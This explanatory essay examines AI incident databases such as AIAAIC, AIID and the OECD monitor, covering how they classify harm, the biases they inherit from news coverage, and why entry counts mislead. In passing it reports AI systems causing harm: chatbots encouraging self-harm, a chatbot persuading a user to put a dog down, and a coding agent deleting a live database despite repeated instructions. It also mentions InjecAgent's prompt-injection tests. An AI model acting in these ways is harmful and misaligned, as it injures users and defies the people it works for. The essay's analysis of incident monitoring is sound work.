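The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify harm, a task AIAAIC gave to volunteers. According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model reads the reports in AIID and rates each incident on 13 categories of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET's taxonomy, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation.

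The tracker has the advantage of scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports that the tracker's data for June 2026 covered 1,498 incidents, whereas AIAAIC's volunteers labelled 39 in their tests. If the developers change a category, they can rerun the model on the whole database. The tracker's severity ratings also separate minor injuries from disasters, which AIAAIC's labels often cannot do.

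The tracker rates incidents one at a time and leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. AIAAIC has a label for such harms. The tracker's "negligible" level also covers both trivial harm and no reported harm, so it cannot show how many incidents were harmless in a given respect.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker team reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The team has not yet published the figures and acknowledges that some misclassifications probably remain. The result is reassuring only to the extent that the experts agree with each other. Vei and colleagues cite evidence that AIID's editors often gave the same incident different severity ratings because the available information was incomplete. AIAAIC could use a language model to label its own backlog, but it would need reliable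 human labels to check the results.

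## What the records can and cannot show

Researchers use AIAAIC mainly as a source of cases and tend to reclassify them. In 2025 Megan Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combined AIAAIC's incidents with those of the AI Incident Database (AIID) for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They kept the 499 in which a generative system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers then recorded the victims, the harms and what had gone wrong in each case, and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

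They found that problems arose more often from how people used the systems than from technical faults. Problems with use appeared in 301 cases, 198 of which involved malicious use. Problems in development and evaluation, such as a chatbot generating false information, appeared in 118. Most incidents harmed someone other than the user, such as the subject of a deepfake.

The researchers also found a harm missing from earlier taxonomies. Several magazines had received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors closed the online submission portals. Incident records are good for finding new types of harm because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that one exists.

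### Why the shares are less reliable

Estimating how common a harm is requires a representative sample, and Li and colleagues warn that theirs probably isn't one. They think the press over-reports sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfake impersonations. Flaws in how companies collect data or build safeguards get less coverage, and people who secretly use AI at work or university have good reason to hide it. Malicious use made up 40% of the 499 cases, but its share of all the harm from generative AI could be much lower.

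Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in an earlier analysis of 639 incident reports. Most of the harm in their data fell on the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. This is plausible, but journalists' interest in deepfake stories could produce the same contrast.

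When the reports did not establish whether anyone had suffered, the researchers assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered significant harm. This rule helps identify possible harms, but it would inflate any estimate of how often they occur.

Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also built taxonomies from public incidents. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 incidents to classify how AI systems fail, and Lee and colleagues reviewed 321 to classify privacy risks. Li and colleagues do not say which databases the incidents came from. Both studies aimed to identify types of problem, and an unrepresentative collection can be good enough for that.

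Allmendinger and colleagues reclassified the records even more thoroughly for a 2026 study comparing incidents with company filings. They used two language models to identify, from each record and the articles it cited, which organisation had provided or deployed the system. They took cases and links from AIAAIC but did not rely on the databases' own labels, partly because those labels follow different definitions. AIID, for example, listed hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers alongside Meta. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement).

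### Missing incidents and reliance on news

The same study gives a rough idea of how much AIAAIC misses. AIAAIC and AIID, which people edit by hand, together supplied 2,872 of the study's 9,001 incidents. The other 6,129, about two-thirds, came only from the OECD's monitor. Some of these may be duplicates that the researchers failed to match, or cases with only a loose link to AI, but such errors would not easily explain so wide a gap. The OECD's software also relies on news, so it cannot find harms that no journalist covered.

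The omissions follow a pattern. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), databases built from news tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people. For example, a robot that injures one worker is more likely to make the news than a welfare algorithm that underpays thousands of claimants by a small amount.

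AIAAIC does not appear to have answered its critics point by point, but its rules imply some replies. It accepts sources other than news, and anyone can submit a case, although something about the case must already have been published. If anything, its test of volume strengthens the press's influence.

AIAAIC is easier to defend on slow harms, because it can probably record them as issues instead of incidents. Li and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of critical thinking, for example, will rarely appear in a database of single events, and that AIAAIC's definition requires an incident to be sudden. But they studied only incidents, so they probably left out some of AIAAIC's records of slow harms.

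### Unverified allegations

An AIAAIC entry can rest on an accusation, as the Memphis turbines entry did. The editors check credibility before they publish, but this presumably means judging the source rather than investigating the event. AIAAIC invites complaints in its welcome sheet, so a company can dispute an entry, but the sheet gives no procedure for handling the objection.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has the same problem but makes it clearer to readers. It defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, and labels its fields "alleged deployer" and "alleged developer". Agarwal and Nene list the equivalent AIAAIC columns as "deployer" and "developer". In its August 2026 guide, AIID also tells editors to consult more detailed rules when attribution is contested, and to note any uncertainty that a colleague could not reconstruct.

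*The Agent Incident Registry*, a 2026 catalogue of 487 failures and security flaws involving AI agents, is stricter still. Its compilers, whose employer sells security products for such agents, require a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation for every record. They also rate their confidence in each record and exclude 52 leads without a retrievable source from all their statistics. AIAAIC could do the same without changing what it covers. The compilers acknowledge, however, that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim.

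Allegations also affect counting. Mengesha and colleagues treat public databases as a "hard lower bound" on harm, since the true amount cannot be less than the amount recorded. This holds only if the recorded harms happened. AIAAIC includes controversies in which nobody has shown an injury, so its total is a lower bound only on public complaints.

### Thin technical detail

Agarwal and Nene object that AIAAIC has no fields for an incident's severity, its root cause or the version of the software involved. Turri and Dzombak make a broader criticism in *Why We Need to Know More*, borrowing biology's distinction between phenotype (what an observer can see of an incident) and genotype (the underlying factors). For example, a record might show that a hiring tool rejected more women than men without identifying the training data that led it to do so. Engineers need to know the underlying factors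 to prevent a repeat. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) also criticizes existing repositories for having no robust way of gathering technical input.

AIAAIC works "outside-in", starting from the reported effects on people rather than from faults in the system. This is a reasonable choice for a project meant for the public, but it means that the records can seldom help an engineer find a fault.

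New fields would not help much. The agent registry was designed to record technical mechanisms, but many of the details are still missing. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not show how the system's safety controls had performed, and in none of them did the sources establish what level of access the agent had to its tools. Journalists rarely have this information, and companies rarely publish it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a slide deck for a US government workshop, therefore suggests channels for engineers and whistleblowers to report failures anonymously.

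### Inconsistent fields and a small team

Changes to the spreadsheet have made older and newer entries harder to compare. AIAAIC also seems to make these changes slowly. Abercrombie and colleagues published the replacement harm taxonomy in July 2024, but Agarwal and Nene's list of AIAAIC's fields, which appears to date from that September, still divides harms into internal and external.

Dates are another difficulty for researchers. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know when each harm began, but for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they matched to filings, they had to use the date a database listed. These figures cover all three databases, so they do not show how often the listed date came from AIAAIC. The researchers got similar results with either date, but relying on listed dates could badly distort a study of how quickly companies respond.

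Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used only AIID, not AIAAIC, in *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of how people assign responsibility after AI harms. They considered the core content of the two databases similar, but chose AIID because its data were the most suitably structured for analysis.

All of these problems are harder to fix because AIAAIC has a small volunteer team. Dixon and Frase describe the existing AI incident databases as ad hoc and at an early stage. If an active editor leaves AIAAIC, fewer cases may be added that year, and an outsider could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. The welcome sheet invites people to volunteer and organisations to become partners. More help would improve coverage, but it would also raise the number of entries even if incidents had not become more common.

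### Harm to workers as a test

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested whether incident trackers could show policymakers how AI was affecting workers in the United States. It examined the OECD's monitor and AIID, but not AIAAIC.

The OECD's monitor returned 600 incidents from January 2023 to August 2024 that its software had tagged as affecting workers. AIID had no such tag, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the news reports for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the matches. This left 57 incidents that directly concerned AI's effects on labour.

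The difference between 600 and 57 is weak evidence of how often AI harms workers. Threats that had not yet materialised made up 35% of the OECD's figure, and the OECD's "workers" tag also covers people who build AI. Ledford counted only harms or risks to which AI had already contributed, and excluded subjects such as the administration of unemployment benefits. The search terms also mattered. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

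News coverage also skewed the OECD's results towards arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy attention to generative AI. Ledford concluded that neither tracker was detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers. AIAAIC might do somewhat better at finding cases because its taxonomy has labels for job loss and loss of livelihood. But it relies on similar news coverage, so it would probably also over-represent screenwriters relative to warehouse staff.

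### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

The number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm reaches the database. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating these separately. A hypothetical chatbot shows why:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
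| Total harms | 100 | 200 |
| Share of harms that reach the database | 2% | 4% |
| Database entries | 2 | 8 |

The number of entries quadruples even though each conversation is half as dangerous as before. Total harm doubles, which matters to a health service planning for patients, but the chatbot is safer. A regulator who saw only the entries could easily conclude that the chatbot's developer had become careless.

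The last share can change if a famous case sends reporters looking for similar ones, if a database recruits more editors, or if AIAAIC changes its definition of an incident, as it has done before. If the share stayed constant, the trend in entries would follow the trend in total harm, even if the database missed most cases. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on this argument when they compare one year with the next. The argument is reasonable for a mature reporting system but weak for AI since 2022, because press interest has changed so much over that period.

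Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users. They found two incidents in 2024, both individual suicides. In 2025 they found 12, but only six concerned individuals. Three others were safety tests that provoked dangerous answers, and three were composite reports, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The researchers' software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them presumably from the composite reports. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated harm at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures the risk per conversation.

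Whether repeated occurrences of the same failure count as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. If a faulty update makes a chatbot give 1,000 people the same bad medical advice, an editor could justify either one entry or 1,000.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. The same method could in principle estimate how many AI incidents there are. Suppose one database lists 1,000 incidents, another lists 800, and 400 appear in both. The second database has found 400 of the first one's 1,000 incidents, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all incidents, its 800 entries are 40% of the total:

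1,000 × 800 ÷ 400 = 2,000

The two databases hold 1,400 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that both have missed another 600.

This works only if an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that draw on the same news do not meet this condition. Suppose 5,000 incidents happened and the press covered 2,000 of them. If the first database records half of the covered incidents and the second records 40%, independently of each other, they will hold 1,000 and 800 incidents and share about 400, as before. The method again gives 2,000, which is the number of incidents the press covered, and misses the other 3,000.

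The estimate may be too low even for the covered incidents. Editors of both databases are more likely to notice a front-page story than a paragraph in a trade magazine, which increases the overlap. If the databases shared 500 incidents instead of 400, the estimate would fall to 1,600, even though the actual number of incidents was the same.

Differences in scope raise the estimate instead, because AIAAIC accepts controversies that AIID would reject, which reduces the overlap. Anyone applying the method to the two databases would first have to remove the entries that only one of them could accept. Even then, the method would not reveal unreported incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* merged 115 duplicates from 17 overlapping types of source, and it warns that such duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

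### What policymakers can use the records for

Policymakers can use incident records to identify types of harm that existing rules or tests miss. The agent registry's compilers compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. Every test involved an attacker planting malicious instructions, but 92 of the failures in the registry involved no attacker. In one reported case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A regulator can ask developers to test for such failures without knowing how common they are.

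The records can also help officials and journalists choose cases to investigate. Entries name the organisations involved and link to the coverage, but an investigator would still have to establish the facts independently, especially where an entry rests on one side's account.

The records can't support rankings of companies or countries. A developer that discloses its failures may have more entries than one that hides them, and the bias towards English-language news probably makes the United States and Britain look worse than countries where fewer people write about AI in English. A few prolific sources can also shift the results. In the agent registry, 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted involved real harm rather than a demonstration that harm was possible. When the compilers removed the ten largest sources, the share rose to 40%.

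A change in the number of entries also cannot show whether a rule has worked. A law that requires companies to disclose incidents will probably increase the number of entries at first, even if it makes their systems safer. If entries fall after a new safety law, the cause could be fewer accidents, but people could also have stopped using the product or reporters could have lost interest. Evaluating the law would require data on how much the systems are used and, ideally, a comparison with similar systems that the law did not cover.

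There is little documented evidence that policymakers have used AIAAIC's records to make decisions. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists policymakers among AIAAIC's users but gives no examples of its use. The closest documented case concerns AIAAIC's design rather than its data. Agarwal works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of India's Ministry of Communications, and Nene at a defence institute under the Ministry of Defence. They reviewed AIAAIC's fields when drafting a proposed standard for recording AI incidents in telecoms, energy and similar networks. They kept several fields that AIID lacks, including sector, purpose and transparency, and added severity and cause.
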